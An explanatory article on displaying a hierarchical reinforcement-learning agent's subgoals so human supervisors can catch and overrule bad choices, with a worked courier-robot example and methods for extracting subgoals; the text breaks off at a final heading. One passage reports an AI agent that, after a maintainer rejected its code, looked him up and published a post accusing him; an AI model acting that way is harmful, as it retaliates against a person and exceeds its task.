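# Showing users a hierarchical agent's subgoals so that they can catch its bad decisions

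## Hierarchical agents and the people who supervise them

A hierarchical agent is a program that makes decisions at two levels. The upper level chooses a subgoal, such as getting a parcel into the next room, and the lower level chooses the individual movements. Engineers usually build such agents with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves through trial and reward. The agents make mistakes, and in many uses a person is present who can overrule them. That person ordinarily sees only the movements. A subgoal explanation is a message that names the subgoal which the current or recommended action serves. The hope is that someone who knows the subgoal may notice sooner when it is the wrong one.

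### From single actions to options

In reinforcement learning, at each time step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number, the reward. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in every state. The goal is long-run reward, so the value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from then on if it keeps to its policy, usually with later rewards counting for less. In symbols, V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], where E is the expected value and the discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, the tenth reward has about 39 per cent of the weight of the first.

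Each action in this scheme lasts one step. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) added courses of action that can last longer, which they called options. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the mathematical name for the setting just described.) An option has three parts: a set of states in which it may start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule for when it ends. Their example is opening a door. The option can start wherever there is a door, and its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it. The ending rule gives each state a probability that the option stops there, which in this case is 0 while the door is shut and 1 once it is open. A single action counts as an option that always ends after one step, so the agent can compare "open the door" directly with "move left".

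The subgoal is the state or condition that the option should bring about, here an open door. It is different from the option's ending rule, though the two are easily confused because a subgoal often supplies that rule, as Luo points out in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides from McGill University. Sutton and colleagues describe an option for docking a robot with its battery charger that ends when the robot has docked or when the charger drops out of sight. Other options end after a time limit. An option can therefore end without reaching its subgoal. It can also have no subgoal, since the definition does not require one. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of the field, use the name "subgoal options" only for those that have an objective attached. Many policies can reach the same subgoal, so a user who reads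 "open the door" learns what the agent is trying to achieve but not whether it will turn the knob or break the lock.

### The two-level loop

Take a robot that has to carry a parcel into the next room.

1. The upper level reads the state and finds the options that can start there. With a closed door ahead, "open the door" is available and "go through the doorway" is not.
2. It selects one of them.
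3. The lower level follows that option's policy, one action per time step.
4. After each action the ending rule determines whether the option continues.
5. When the option ends, the upper level reads the new state and selects again.

Klissarov and colleagues call this pattern call-and-return. Many researchers call the upper level the manager and the lower level the worker, names that come from a scheme in which managers set subgoals and reward workers for reaching them.

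In step 2, the upper level usually selects an option by its option value, which is the total reward expected if the agent takes that option in the present state and then continues as usual. This total includes reward collected both during the option and afterwards, so a quick option can have a lower value than a slow one that leaves the robot better placed. A trained agent estimates these values from experience. If an estimate is wrong, the upper level may select a bad option, and the lower level can still carry it out smoothly.

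Sutton and colleagues considered an agent that, at each step, compares the value of continuing its current option with the value of choosing again, and drops the option if continuing is worth less. They proved that, with correct values, this never does worse than running every option to its end. In one of their examples, an agent navigating by seven landmarks took 600 steps when it walked all the way to each landmark on its route, and 474 when it switched early and cut the corners. The best possible route took 425. The drawback for anyone watching is that the agent can now abandon an announced subgoal at any step.

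### Why designers build agents this way

Researchers build hierarchical agents mostly to speed up learning. Klissarov and colleagues name three ways a hierarchy can help. An agent explores better if it commits to reaching a particular place than if it keeps changing direction from one action to the next. It can trace a late success or failure to one of a few large decisions instead of one of hundreds of small ones. It can also reuse an option from one task in another.

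Sutton and colleagues showed the effect on planning in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. They computed the value of every cell, working outwards from a goal in one of the hallways. With single moves, accurate values spread by one cell per round of computation, but with options that lead to the hallways, the whole map had accurate values after two rounds.

Once the goal was in the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could no longer solve the task completely, because they lead only to hallways. A fixed set of options can exclude the best behaviour. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot that has a ready-made skill for opening doors but meets a door that sticks and needs a push and a jiggle. The agent's best available option may therefore still be a poor one, and in that case a supervisor won't help by choosing another from the agent's own list.

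Researchers originally developed hierarchical policies to improve performance and generalisation, not to make agents understandable, as Saulières (2026) notes in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, which covers more than 250 papers. Of the 20 works on such policies that he groups together, 12 concern interpretability. Klissarov and colleagues write that not every hierarchical method produces behaviour that people can follow. When one does, they add, a sequence such as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor" is far easier to read than the forces at a robot's joints, and a person might correct the agent at that level.

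### Two ways to overrule an agent

In some systems, the agent recommends actions and the user carries them out. *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems* (Das, Kim and Chernova, 2022) studies one such system. The system proposes the next action, the user performs that action or a different one, and the system then makes a new proposal based on the resulting state. A bad recommendation does harm only if the user follows it, and the user has to judge each time whether the proposed action is the best one available.

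In one arrangement, the agent acts and the user may stop it. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (Menkes, Hallak and Amir, 2025) formalizes this. At every step the user sees the current state and can end the agent's control, after which she acts in its place for a set number of steps and the team incurs a set penalty. The motivating examples are drivers of autonomous cars, factory operators whose robots get stuck, and healthcare. The user needs to take over often enough to stop a poor policy, but not so often that the agent becomes pointless. Menkes and colleagues doubt that people can read an explanation of each state in real time and decide at once whether to intervene, so they show users a selection of the agent's past episodes beforehand. The same doubt applies to live subgoal explanations, though less so if one subgoal covers many steps.

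*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) distinguishes two ways of stopping an agent: interruption, which pauses or halts it, and takeover, in which the user takes control of the task environment or of steps in the agent's workflow. In both cases, the designer has to decide whether the system aborts, finishes, or tries to undo an action already under way.

When the user does nothing, a recommendation lapses, but an acting agent carries on. This matters more as agents work alone for longer. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which analyses incidents with AI agents in general rather than hierarchical ones, describes how users of more autonomous agents have fewer chances to intervene before actions take effect, and so rely more on setting constraints in advance or stopping the system after unwanted behaviour has begun. In one case, a software maintainer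 rejected a code contribution because an AI agent had written it. The agent then looked up information about him and published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping. Displaying an agent's current objective helps in such a case only if the display appears before the agent publishes the post.

### Where the idea of showing subgoals came from

Das and colleagues start from the psychological observation that people tend to break a long task into parts and hold those parts in mind as subgoals. They cite work going back to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's *Human Problem Solving* (1972). If users already think of a task this way, they should find it easy to check an explanation in the same terms against their own picture of the task. But this research concerns how people organise tasks, and only experiments with users can show whether they judge a machine's subgoals equally well.

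A second source was research on explaining automated plans, which are sequences of actions that a program computes to reach a goal. This research usually addresses the questions "why this plan?" and "why not that one?". One technique, the causal link chain, justifies an action by what it makes possible later in the plan. In a kitchen, it might produce "Chop the tomato for the salad meal or pasta meal or veggie burger meal", which is accurate but not very helpful. Das and colleagues compared it with a subgoal explanation, which names only the salad. Earlier researchers had also used subgoals, but to explain why a planning problem had no solution or to label plans that were already optimal.

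Earlier research on decision support rested on the same assumption. Systems such as RADAR, which helped experts make plans, were designed to explain recommendations on the premise that the underlying planner was always right. A user who rejected a recommendation must then have misunderstood it, and a good explanation would persuade her to accept it. Das and colleagues instead studied a system that sometimes recommends a suboptimal action and may become unavailable, and whose users are novices who cannot easily tell good advice from bad. Its explanations have to help users reject bad advice as well as accept good advice, which the researchers tested in a cooking game with 105 participants.

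In *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions*, Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2025) reasoned that people coordinate through a shared sense of the subtasks in a job. They built a hierarchical agent, HA², on that pattern for Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and serve soup. HA² scored over 18 per cent higher than the agents they compared it with, both with unfamiliar artificial partners and with human ones, but it did not tell its partners which subtask it had chosen. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) added text or speech messages that told the partner the agent's chosen subtask.

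### Planners and trained agents

Das and colleagues gave users a planner. A person specifies each action's preconditions, effects and cost, and the program searches for a low-cost sequence of actions that reaches the goal. If the user departs from that plan, it searches again. The researchers defined the subgoals themselves, making each one a meal to deliver, and had the system match every action in the finished plan to a meal. They also introduced the errors, by corrupting the planner's optimal plans with an action swapped in from a later meal.

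HA² learned both levels from reward. Its lower level received +1 for completing its assigned subtask and −1 for doing something else. Its upper level received 20 points for each soup served, and learned to choose among twelve subtasks, including "pick up onion from dispenser", "place onion in pot" and a catch-all "unknown". It chooses again at every time step, because Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found that this improved learning and performance. Fernandes and Sardinha kept the lower level and trained their own upper level for a single kitchen layout. They stress that their upper level reacts to what it currently observes and has no model for looking ahead. A stated subtask is therefore the agent's current choice, which may change a moment later, and the agent keeps no record of why it changed or what else it considered.

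The planner's subgoals belong to a worked-out sequence, while those in HA² do not. Each of the planner's subgoals also covers a whole meal, whereas one in HA² covers a single pick-up or put-down. HA², the trained agent, has the advantage that its lower level receives the chosen subtask as an input, so the subtask directly shapes the next action. The planner's meal labels are added after the plan is complete. Trained agents in general do not share this advantage. In FuN, the earlier design that HA² adapts, the upper level passes down a direction in an abstract space of numbers, which no user could read. Making such subgoals legible is a research problem in itself.

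The biggest difference may be in the mistakes. If an agent is working on the wrong meal, the message that names the meal reveals the error. A trained upper level makes mistakes because of what it did or did not learn, and its bad choices may not sound odd when a message describes them. The boundary between the two kinds of system is not sharp, since Saulières lists three works that use a planner for the upper level and reinforcement learning for the lower. But the two user studies fall on either side of it, and they also gave users different roles. Participants in Das and colleagues' study could reject the planner's proposals. In Fernandes and Sardinha's study, participants each steered their own cook and teamed up with a trained agent, whose choices they could adapt to but not overrule.

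## Which mistakes a stated subgoal can reveal

Naming the subgoal is useful when the same action could serve more than one end. In an example from Das and colleagues, workers in a car factory fasten bolts for both the chassis and the drivetrain. An instruction to fasten bolts doesn't show which of the two the system is working on, but the subgoal's name does. Whether the name also reveals a mistake depends on whether the upper level picked the wrong subgoal or the agent failed while pursuing a good one.

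### Measuring a bad choice

In symbols, the option value of an option o that starts in state s, lasts k steps and ends in state s′ is

Q(s, o) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(s′)],

where the last term covers everything after the option has ended. The value gap is the value of the best available option minus the value of the chosen one:

gap(s, o) = max Q(s, o′) − Q(s, o),

where o′ ranges over all the options that can start in s. A choice is suboptimal when its gap is above zero. The gap is also the most a user can gain by switching the agent to another of its options, before subtracting whatever the intervention costs.

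The measure also applies to planners. If we treat the cost of each action in Das and colleagues' kitchen as an undiscounted negative reward, the value gap of a bad recommendation is the amount it adds to the cost of the best plan still possible. The researchers could tell good recommendations from bad because they started from optimal plans. For a trained agent, the true values are usually unknown, because a designer who knew them would have given them to the agent.

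In an invented example, a courier robot stands in a long corridor with a parcel. It earns 20 points for delivering the parcel and loses 1 point per minute, again without discounting. The east door is at one end of the corridor. The west door is in the other direction, and the charging dock is on the way to it.

| Option | Minutes to get there | Minutes from there to delivery | True value | Robot's estimate |
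|---|---|---|---|---|
| East door | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Charging dock | 2 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| West door | 4 | 11 | 5 | 9 |

The robot learned the western route when a gate outside the door was open and the second leg took 7 minutes. The gate is now locked, and the detour takes 11 minutes. The robot still goes west because its estimate for that route, 9, is the highest. The value gap is 8 − 5 = 3, but it is zero by the robot's own estimates, so the robot has no internal sign of a mistake.

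Someone who sees only the robot's movements can't tell a trip to the dock from a trip to the west door for the first two minutes, until the robot drives past the dock. At that point the dock is worth 8, the west door 7 and the east door 6, so the user can recover at most 1 point. A minute later the user can recover nothing, because the robot has gone so far that the detour is now its best choice. A user who reads "west door" at the start can still recover all 3 points.

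### Wrong subgoals

A user can spot this mistake from the subgoal's name only if she can rank the subgoals herself. A user who knows about the locked gate can tell that "west door" is the wrong choice, but to anyone else the robot seems sensible because it is heading for the nearer of two doors. The errors in the kitchen experiment were wrong subgoals, so we can learn little from its results about the other failures described below.

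*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) splits an option's value into the reward for carrying out the subtask and the reward for completing the rest of the job afterwards. Its example is a taxi on a small grid that loses 1 point per action and gains 20 for delivering a passenger. Fetching the passenger takes one move and a pick-up, so the first part is worth −2. Driving to the destination and dropping the passenger off takes eight actions, so the second part is worth 20 − 8 = 12, and the total is 10. For the courier's trip west, the true values of the two parts are −4 and 9, while the robot's estimates are −4 and 13, so its error is entirely in the second part. A user who reads "west door" is well placed to judge that part, because she can ask whether the west door is a useful place to be. The name helps her much less in judging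 how well the robot will get there.

A trained agent may eventually correct such an error itself, but slowly. In one standard learning rule, which Sutton and colleagues used in their experiments, the agent updates its estimate each time an option ends:

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α[r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)].

Here r is the discounted reward collected during the option, and α is the step size, the fraction of the discrepancy that the agent corrects on each update. In this example, α is 1/4 and every trip starts from the same spot. On the first trip west, the robot reaches the door in four minutes, as predicted. The rule uses the old estimate of 13 for the rest of the journey, so the estimate for the west door stays at 9. The second leg then takes longer than predicted, which lowers the 13 to 12. The estimate for the west door falls to 8.75 on the second trip, about 8.38 on the third and 7.95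 on the fourth, which is below the east door's 8. By then the robot has made four bad trips and lost 12 points. A user who knows about the gate could have stopped the robot before the first trip.

An agent that is still learning may make some bad choices deliberately, to gather experience. Sutton and colleagues' learning agents, for example, picked an option at random one time in ten. A user who sees an odd subgoal can't tell from its name alone whether the agent chose it to explore. If she overrules every such choice, the agent won't gain that experience.

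### Good subgoals that still go wrong

**Bad execution.** Suppose the robot picks the east door, but its lower level takes it through a crowded canteen, so the trip takes ten minutes instead of six. The message "east door" is accurate, and the subgoal looks right. To notice the problem, the user has to know the route or how long the trip should take.

Bad execution can also make a good choice look wrong. An option's value depends on how the agent carries it out, and with the canteen route the east door is worth only 4. If the upper level has learned this, and has also corrected its estimate for the west door, it will select the dock, which is worth 6. A user who knows the building better than the robot does, but not how well the robot drives in it, may have the six-minute route in mind, overrule "charging dock" in favour of the east door and lose 2 points.

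**An option held too long.** Under call-and-return, the agent can't change course until its option ends, even if new circumstances have made the option a poor one. Klissarov and colleagues call this limitation commitment. If someone locks the east door after the courier robot has set off for it, the robot still drives all the way there. The message is still "east door", which was right at the start, but a user who learns about the lock can now tell from it that the robot is heading for a locked door.

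An agent can pursue the right subgoals in the right order and still lose time by switching between them too late. Sutton and colleagues simulated an object that had to move from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One controller brought it to a stop at position 1, and another could take it to position 2 from anywhere beyond 0.5. When the agent ran the first controller to its end, the object nearly stopped halfway and the trip took over 200 steps. Switching to the second controller earlier cut the trip to 121 steps. A user who read "go to 1" and then "go to 2" would have seen no mistake, because only the timing of the switch was wrong.

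An agent may also abandon its options before they achieve anything. If it learns its options and may interrupt them freely, it can learn to end each one after a single step, as Klissarov and colleagues note, and the hierarchy then has no effect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common remedy, a deliberation cost, which penalises the agent for ending options frequently. According to the same text, agents that learn their own options often end up with several that behave almost identically. Giving those options different names would suggest to users that the agent's choice between them matters more than it does.

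A stated subgoal that keeps changing can reveal a mistake even if no single subgoal is wrong, so the user has to look at the sequence. Frequent changes do not prove a fault, though, because some agents, such as HA², choose their subgoal again at every step by design.

The value gap does not reveal a missing option. Suppose there is also a loading bay right beside the courier, from which delivery takes nine minutes. Leaving that way would be worth 11, but the robot has no option that leads there. It picks the east door, its best available option, so the value gap is zero even though the robot forgoes 3 points. Sutton and colleagues distinguish V*, the best value possible with any sequence of actions, from V*_O, the best value possible with the option set O. The value gap measures only a loss within O, so it excludes the difference between V* and V*_O.

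Dietterich identifies two ways a hierarchy can rule out the best behaviour. First, a subtask may permit only some actions, as when the taxi cannot pick anyone up while navigating. Second, a subtask runs until it reaches one of its end states, so every plan has to pass through one of those states. In either case the stated subgoal looks reasonable. To find the fault, the user must know that a better route exists and that the agent has no option for it.

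**An unreachable subgoal.** In many trained agents, the upper level can set any point in a space as the subgoal, including points the lower level cannot reach. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists this as a practical difficulty with such designs. The lower level typically earns more reward the closer it gets to the target, so it can learn to approach a subgoal without ever reaching it. The agent in *S3* (2026) receives a new subgoal after a fixed number of steps, and the paper calls the lower level's actual position at that point the "landing state". A message that names the subgoal describes the target, but the agent may end up somewhere else.

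Designers have tried to reduce the mismatch during training. HIRO, a method from 2018, relabels the upper level's past subgoals to fit what the lower level actually did. *Strict Subgoal Execution* (2025) stores failed, partly successful and successful attempts, and uses them to identify unreliable subgoals. Such a record could also help the user. If the courier were heading for the top of a ramp that is too steep for it, "top of the ramp" might sound like an excellent choice to her until she learned that the robot had failed to get there nine times out of ten. Without the record, she may mistake the failure for bad execution and tell the robot to try again.

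The table applies these failures to the courier.

| Failure | What the user sees | Does the name alone expose it? | What else the user must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong subgoal | "West door" | Yes, if she already knows that the east door is better | Conditions beyond each door, and how well the robot reaches it |
| Right subgoal, badly executed | "East door", while the robot crosses the canteen | No | The usual route or travel time |
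| Option held too long | "East door", after someone has locked it | No | What has changed since the robot chose |
| Option dropped too soon | A message that keeps changing | No, but the sequence may | Whether the agent chooses afresh at every step by design |
| No option for the best route | "East door", the best on the robot's list | No | That the loading bay exists and the robot has no option for it |
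| Subgoal out of reach | "Top of the ramp", while the robot stops short | Only if she knows the robot's limits | How often the robot has reached this subgoal before |

### When every part is optimal and the whole is not

An agent can also choose the right subgoal, carry it out flawlessly and still waste time. Dietterich explains this by distinguishing two kinds of optimal policy. A hierarchically optimal policy achieves the most reward of any policy the hierarchy permits. In a recursively optimal policy, each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it. Recursive optimality is weaker, because the best way to complete one subtask can make the next one harder.

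His example is a robot in the left of two rooms connected by two doors, with a goal in the right room. The robot loses 1 point per move. It must first leave the left room, then go to the goal, which is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower. The designer has defined the first subtask only as getting out, so the robot learns to take the nearest door. Suppose it starts one move from the lower door and three from the upper. It leaves by the lower door and needs 1 + 6 = 7 moves, although the upper route would have taken 3 + 2 = 5. It leaves the room as quickly as possible and then takes the shortest path from that door to the goal.

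"Leave the room" is the correct subgoal here, so a user who reads it has no reason to object. The subgoal doesn't specify which door to use, and the agent chooses the wrong one. The upper level cannot correct this mistake by selecting a different subgoal, because the agent has to leave the room to make progress.

Designers accept this weaker standard because an agent can learn a subtask once and use it in many places if the subtask doesn't depend on what comes after it. Dietterich also describes ways to repair the example. The designer can assign each door a value in the exit subtask, −2 for the upper and −6 for the lower, so that the robot takes the upper door, but the designer must guess these values correctly. The designer can also create several versions of the subtask that favour different end states, and let the agent learn which works best. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive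 Cost Functions* (2010) describes another remedy, in which the designer passes relevant facts to the subtask as parameters. If these include the final destination, the agent can choose its exit accordingly.

Having a separate subtask for each door would also improve the explanation. The message would then read "leave by the lower door", and a user who knew where the goal was could object. How finely the designer divides the task therefore affects which mistakes a subgoal's name can expose. However, a finer division gives users more messages to read.

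A badly defined end condition can be worse than a detour. Dietterich describes what happens if the robot may also move back west, and the subtask for the right room counts as complete when the robot reaches the goal or leaves that room. From most cells, the shortest way to complete the subtask is to go back through a door. The robot then leaves the left room and the right room in turn forever, succeeding at every subtask. No single message would alarm a user, but someone who saw the last four in a row would notice the loop.

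### What an agent can correct by itself

An agent can catch some of these failures without a person by stopping option o in state s whenever the value of continuing, Q(s, o), is less than V(s), the value of choosing again with its usual policy for selecting options. Sutton and colleagues' interruption theorem guarantees that this lowers the value of no state and raises the value of every state from which the agent has some chance of making such a stop. This holds even if the agent misses some opportunities to stop.

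The proof first considers an agent that uses the new stopping rule for one option and then behaves as it used to. The rule changes what the agent does only if it reaches a state where stopping is better, and there it gets the higher value of choosing again instead of the value of continuing. Using the rule once therefore cannot make the agent do worse, and the same argument applies to every later option.

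This works well when an agent follows an option for too long. If the courier robot's value estimates are correct and account for the locked east door, the robot can turn round as soon as it detects the lock. The theorem does not help with the trip to the west door.

When the agent chooses afresh, it uses the same policy as before. The courier's policy selects the west door from the starting point, so V(s) there is the value of going to the west door. Even with the true values, continuing and choosing afresh are both worth 5, so the robot carries on. The theorem guarantees that the agent does no worse than its old behaviour, which may have been poor.

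The other is that the theorem assumes true values, while a trained agent has only estimates. When the courier sets off, it estimates 9 for the west door and 8 for the east. After one minute, the west door is closer and the estimates are 10 and 7. Going west is a mistake, but however often the courier rechecks on the way there, its estimates still favor the west door.

Interruption can even do harm when the robot's estimates are wrong. Suppose the user sees the subgoal "west door" and sends the robot east, which raises the true value from 5 to 8. If the robot immediately checks again, it compares its estimate of 8 for the east door with its estimate of 9 for the west door, and turns back west. The user's correction lasts only if the system suspends that check or corrects the estimate for the west door.

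A person can help because her information doesn't come from the robot's training. She doesn't need to know that the doors are worth 8 and 5, only that the east door is better, which she can tell if she has seen the locked gate. If she makes the same mistake as the robot and thinks the gate is open, she will read "west door" and let the robot continue.

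## Extracting subgoals and checking that they guide behaviour

The courier's user could read "west door" because the robot picks from a list of named options. Many agents have no such list. Some set their subgoals as coordinates, some as strings of numbers that mean nothing to a person, and some have no subgoals at all, so the designer has to extract one before there is anything to show. The more work this takes, the easier it is to end up with a subgoal that sounds right but doesn't govern the agent's behaviour, which makes the explanation unfaithful.

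### Reading the choice from a named list

If every option has a name, a program only has to print the name of the option the upper level selected. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Automatically Learning to Compose Subtasks* (2024) describes an agent with a list of named options.

Someone has to write the list of subgoals. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2020) wrote one for exercises in a strategy game in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft II with Human Expertise in Subgoals Selection*. For an exercise in collecting minerals and gas, their subtasks included BuildRefinery, followed by CollectGasWithRefineries because collecting gas requires a refinery. They used the subtasks to organise training. Each had its own reward, and the agent moved to the next one once its average reward passed a threshold. To show the subtasks' names during play, a designer also needs an upper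 level that selects among them. If that level selects BuildRefineryAndCollectGas, another subtask on the list, the user can't tell which of the two jobs the agent is doing.

An option's name describes what its designers intended it to do, but the lower level may do something else. In the 2024 design, the agent sometimes completes a different subtask from the one it selected, much as the courier reaches the charging dock on its way to the west door. The upper level therefore learns from the subtask the agent completed. This corrects the training, but the selected subtask shown to users may still differ from what the agent does next.

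### Decoding coordinates and learned vectors

Subgoals that are coordinates are fairly easy to show. In *MGHRL* (2019), a method for simulated robot arms, the upper level outputs a position for the gripper. The lower level has a limited number of actions to get there, and the subgoal counts as reached if the gripper comes within a set distance of that position. A designer can mark the position on a picture of the workspace.

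Subgoals take more work to extract from *HRL4IN* (2019), a method for robots that both drive and handle objects. Each subgoal is a desired change relative to the state in which the upper level chose it. A second output determines whether the robot uses its base, its arm or both, and therefore which components of the change count. To recover the target, the display has to add the change to the original state and drop the components that don't count.

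Suppose the courier works this way, and its corridor is measured in minutes of travel, with the start at 0, the east door at +6, the dock at −2 and the west door at −4. The upper level outputs −3.9, which is close enough to −4 for the display to name the west door. A minute later the robot is at −1, and if the display adds the same output to that position, it gets −4.9, which is past the door. An output of −3 would be halfway between the dock and the west door, and a display that always prints the nearest name would show a destination the robot doesn't have.

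A subgoal can also be accurate but uninformative. In *HIQL* (2023), a subgoal is a state the agent should reach a fixed number of steps from now. For the courier robot, this might be an ordinary stretch of corridor, and the user would have to guess where the robot was going next.

Learned vectors have no units at all. The best-known example is Director, an agent from *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (2022) that learns from images. *MRS* (2025) describes its procedure:

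1. A learned model of the environment compresses what the agent observes into a state vector.
2. A second pair of networks, an autoencoder, learns to squeeze state vectors into a short code and to restore them.
3. Every K steps, the upper level picks a code.
4. The decoder turns the code into a state vector, which becomes the lower level's subgoal.

To show a subgoal to a person, the designer adds a step that turns the state vector into a picture. The short code helps the agent, because the upper level would otherwise have to choose among all possible state vectors, and good ones are hard to find, as *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. Even the short codes are too numerous to name by hand. *Hieros* (2023), a related agent whose subgoals also decode into game images, uses codes with eight components that each have eight possible values,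 giving about 16.8 million (8⁸) codes.

Director's pictures are useful, but they can omit information about the agent's behaviour and include details it ignores. When it controlled a simulated humanoid, the decoded subgoal was a body with open arms, and the lower level responded with energetic forward jumps. The subgoal vector could include speed, which a still picture can't show. In the video game Pong, the upper level's subgoal was a higher score on the scoreboard, and the lower level handled the rest, so a user would have learned nothing about how the agent would try to win the next point. In a maze, the lower level reached the right balloons regardless of the wall textures in the picture, so a user who objected to the textures would have been objecting to something the agent ignored.

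More recent work still relies on pictures. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) plans entirely with vectors at both levels and decodes the subgoals into images only so that people can look at them. A flaw in the decoder would mislead the viewer without affecting the agent.

### Inferring a subgoal from where options end

Some agents have options but no stated subgoals. To infer one, the designer can run an option many times, record where it ends, and look for a condition that is common at the endings but rare otherwise. Suppose the designer records 200 runs of an unnamed option that the courier has. The robot stops at the west door in 170 of them and runs out of time elsewhere in the other 30.

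"At the west door" is true at 85 per cent of this option's endings and at, say, 2 per cent of all moments. "In the corridor" is true at 95 per cent of the endings but also at 90 per cent of all moments, so it barely distinguishes the endings from other moments. "At the west door" is therefore the better guess at the option's subgoal.

The method needs many runs and a list of conditions to try, and it can't separate conditions that always occur together. If a drinks machine stands beside the west door, the option's endings fit "reach the drinks machine" as well as "reach the west door", and the designer would have to move the machine to find out which is right. An option also doesn't have to end in one recognisable state. Rafati and Noelle (2018), in *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, treat an option as a passage from one set of states to another,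 such as from one room to the next. If an option learned to stop after a single step, its endings will be scattered across many states, and the designer should not make up a subgoal for it.

### Recovering structure from a flat agent

A flat agent has a single policy that maps each state directly to an action. It has no upper level from which to read subgoals, so designers look for structure in the environment, in the agent's behaviour or in its internal activity.

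#### Bottleneck states

A bottleneck is a state that the agent must pass through to get from one part of its environment to another. In this grid of 19 cells the agent moves up, down, left or right, and D is a doorway between two rooms.

```
a b c   j k l
d e f D m n o
g h i   p q r
```

One way to find the bottleneck is to remove each cell in turn and count how many pairs of the remaining cells this disconnects. Without D, none of the nine cells on the left can reach any of the nine on the right, so removing it disconnects 9 × 9 = 81 pairs. Removing f cuts off the other eight cells on the left from D and the right-hand room, which disconnects 8 × 10 = 80 pairs. Removing m also disconnects 80. Removing any other cell disconnects no pairs, because the agent can walk round the gap. The program then groups f, D and m, since they are neighbours, and keeps D because it has the highest count.

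The count fails if there is a second doorway between c and j, because there is then always another way round and every score drops to zero. Counting how many shortest routes use each cell works better here, since all 81 routes between the rooms still go through one doorway or the other.

Both counts need a map of every state and move. Rafati and Noelle point out that such a map soon becomes impractical to build as the environment grows. They describe an earlier method that analysed the map of the first screen of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game. It produced thousands of candidate subgoals, and researchers needed game-specific rules of thumb to pick out the useful ones.

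A more basic problem with using bottlenecks to explain an agent is that calculating them doesn't involve the agent. D is a bottleneck even for an agent that only has to walk from a to i. Bottlenecks give the designer a list of candidate subgoals, but only the agent's behaviour can show which of them, if any, it is heading for.

#### Clusters of experience

Rafati and Noelle find subgoals without a map, by clustering a small memory of the agent's recent experience and looking for outliers. In their example, a grid of four rooms, the agent earns 10 points for finding a key and 100 for then reaching a car. The useful subgoals are the doorways, the key and the car. Since most steps bring no reward, the step that collects the key is easy to pick out as an outlier.

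In the two-room grid, sorting the visited cells into two clusters by position would put the boundary at D. With four clusters, some boundaries would run through the middle of a room, where nothing of interest happens. The designer has to choose the number of clusters, and clustering can't identify places the agent has never visited.

#### Causal links between subgoals

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions*, look for subgoals that make other subgoals possible. They developed the method to train hierarchical agents faster, but the resulting graph of subgoals could also support an explanation such as "collecting stone, which the pickaxe requires".

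In one example, a craftsman needs wood and stone to make a pickaxe. The agent first learns to collect both reliably. It then makes sure it has one of them, say stone, acts at random for a while and records what else becomes possible. Next it adds wood and repeats the test. If the pickaxe becomes possible only when the agent has both, the graph gets an "and" link. It would get an "or" link if either were enough.

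To measure how much a set of subgoals matters, the researchers compare two expected outcomes. For stone, with wood held at zero, the effect is

E[pickaxe | do(stone = 1), do(wood = 0)] − E[pickaxe | do(stone = 0), do(wood = 0)],

where "do" means that the experimenter, or the agent, sets the value deliberately instead of waiting for it to occur. The result is 0 − 0 = 0, because no amount of stone makes a pickaxe without wood. A test of stone alone might lead a designer to conclude that it is irrelevant, while a test of the two together gives a positive effect.

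The method assumes that someone has already divided the environment into separate, meaningful variables, such as "number of stones". It also assumes that a subgoal, once achieved, stays achieved. This holds for a skill or a permanent tool, but not for a battery that runs down or a door that someone may lock again. Like a bottleneck, a causal graph shows what is useful for the task, which is not always what the agent is currently pursuing.

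#### Behaviour trees

A behaviour tree is a branching plan in which the agent tries one option first and, if it fails, tries another. In *Mental Model Alignment*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) build such trees from recordings of a flat agent. They train an autoencoder to reproduce the recordings, then hide one step at a time and measure how much worse the reproduction gets. The step whose removal worsens it most becomes a subgoal. Recordings that contain the subgoal form plan A, which the program splits into the steps before and after it, and the remaining recordings form plan B. The program repeats the process within each part, then prunes the tree to make it easier to read.

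The researchers tested this on six Atari games, using 100 recordings per game, each up to 20 steps long. Ten participants answered 85 per cent of questions about the agent correctly with these trees, compared with 65 to 75 per cent with three other methods, and reported less mental effort. The comparison is rough because there were so few participants, and it measured how well they understood the explanations without checking that the explanations were faithful.

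The tree may not faithfully represent the agent it is supposed to explain. In Pong the tree scored 18.9 on average and the agent scored 17.9, so the two must sometimes behave differently. The researchers also measure how closely the tree follows the recordings, but they rank the recordings by reward and give lower ranks less weight. If each rank counts 10 per cent less than the one above, the worst of 20 recordings has about 14 per cent of the weight of the best. The recordings with the least weight matter most to a user who wants to catch bad decisions. Pruning adds to the problem because it removes plan B first within a layer, although the stated aim is to preserve important contingency plans.

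#### Probing internal activity

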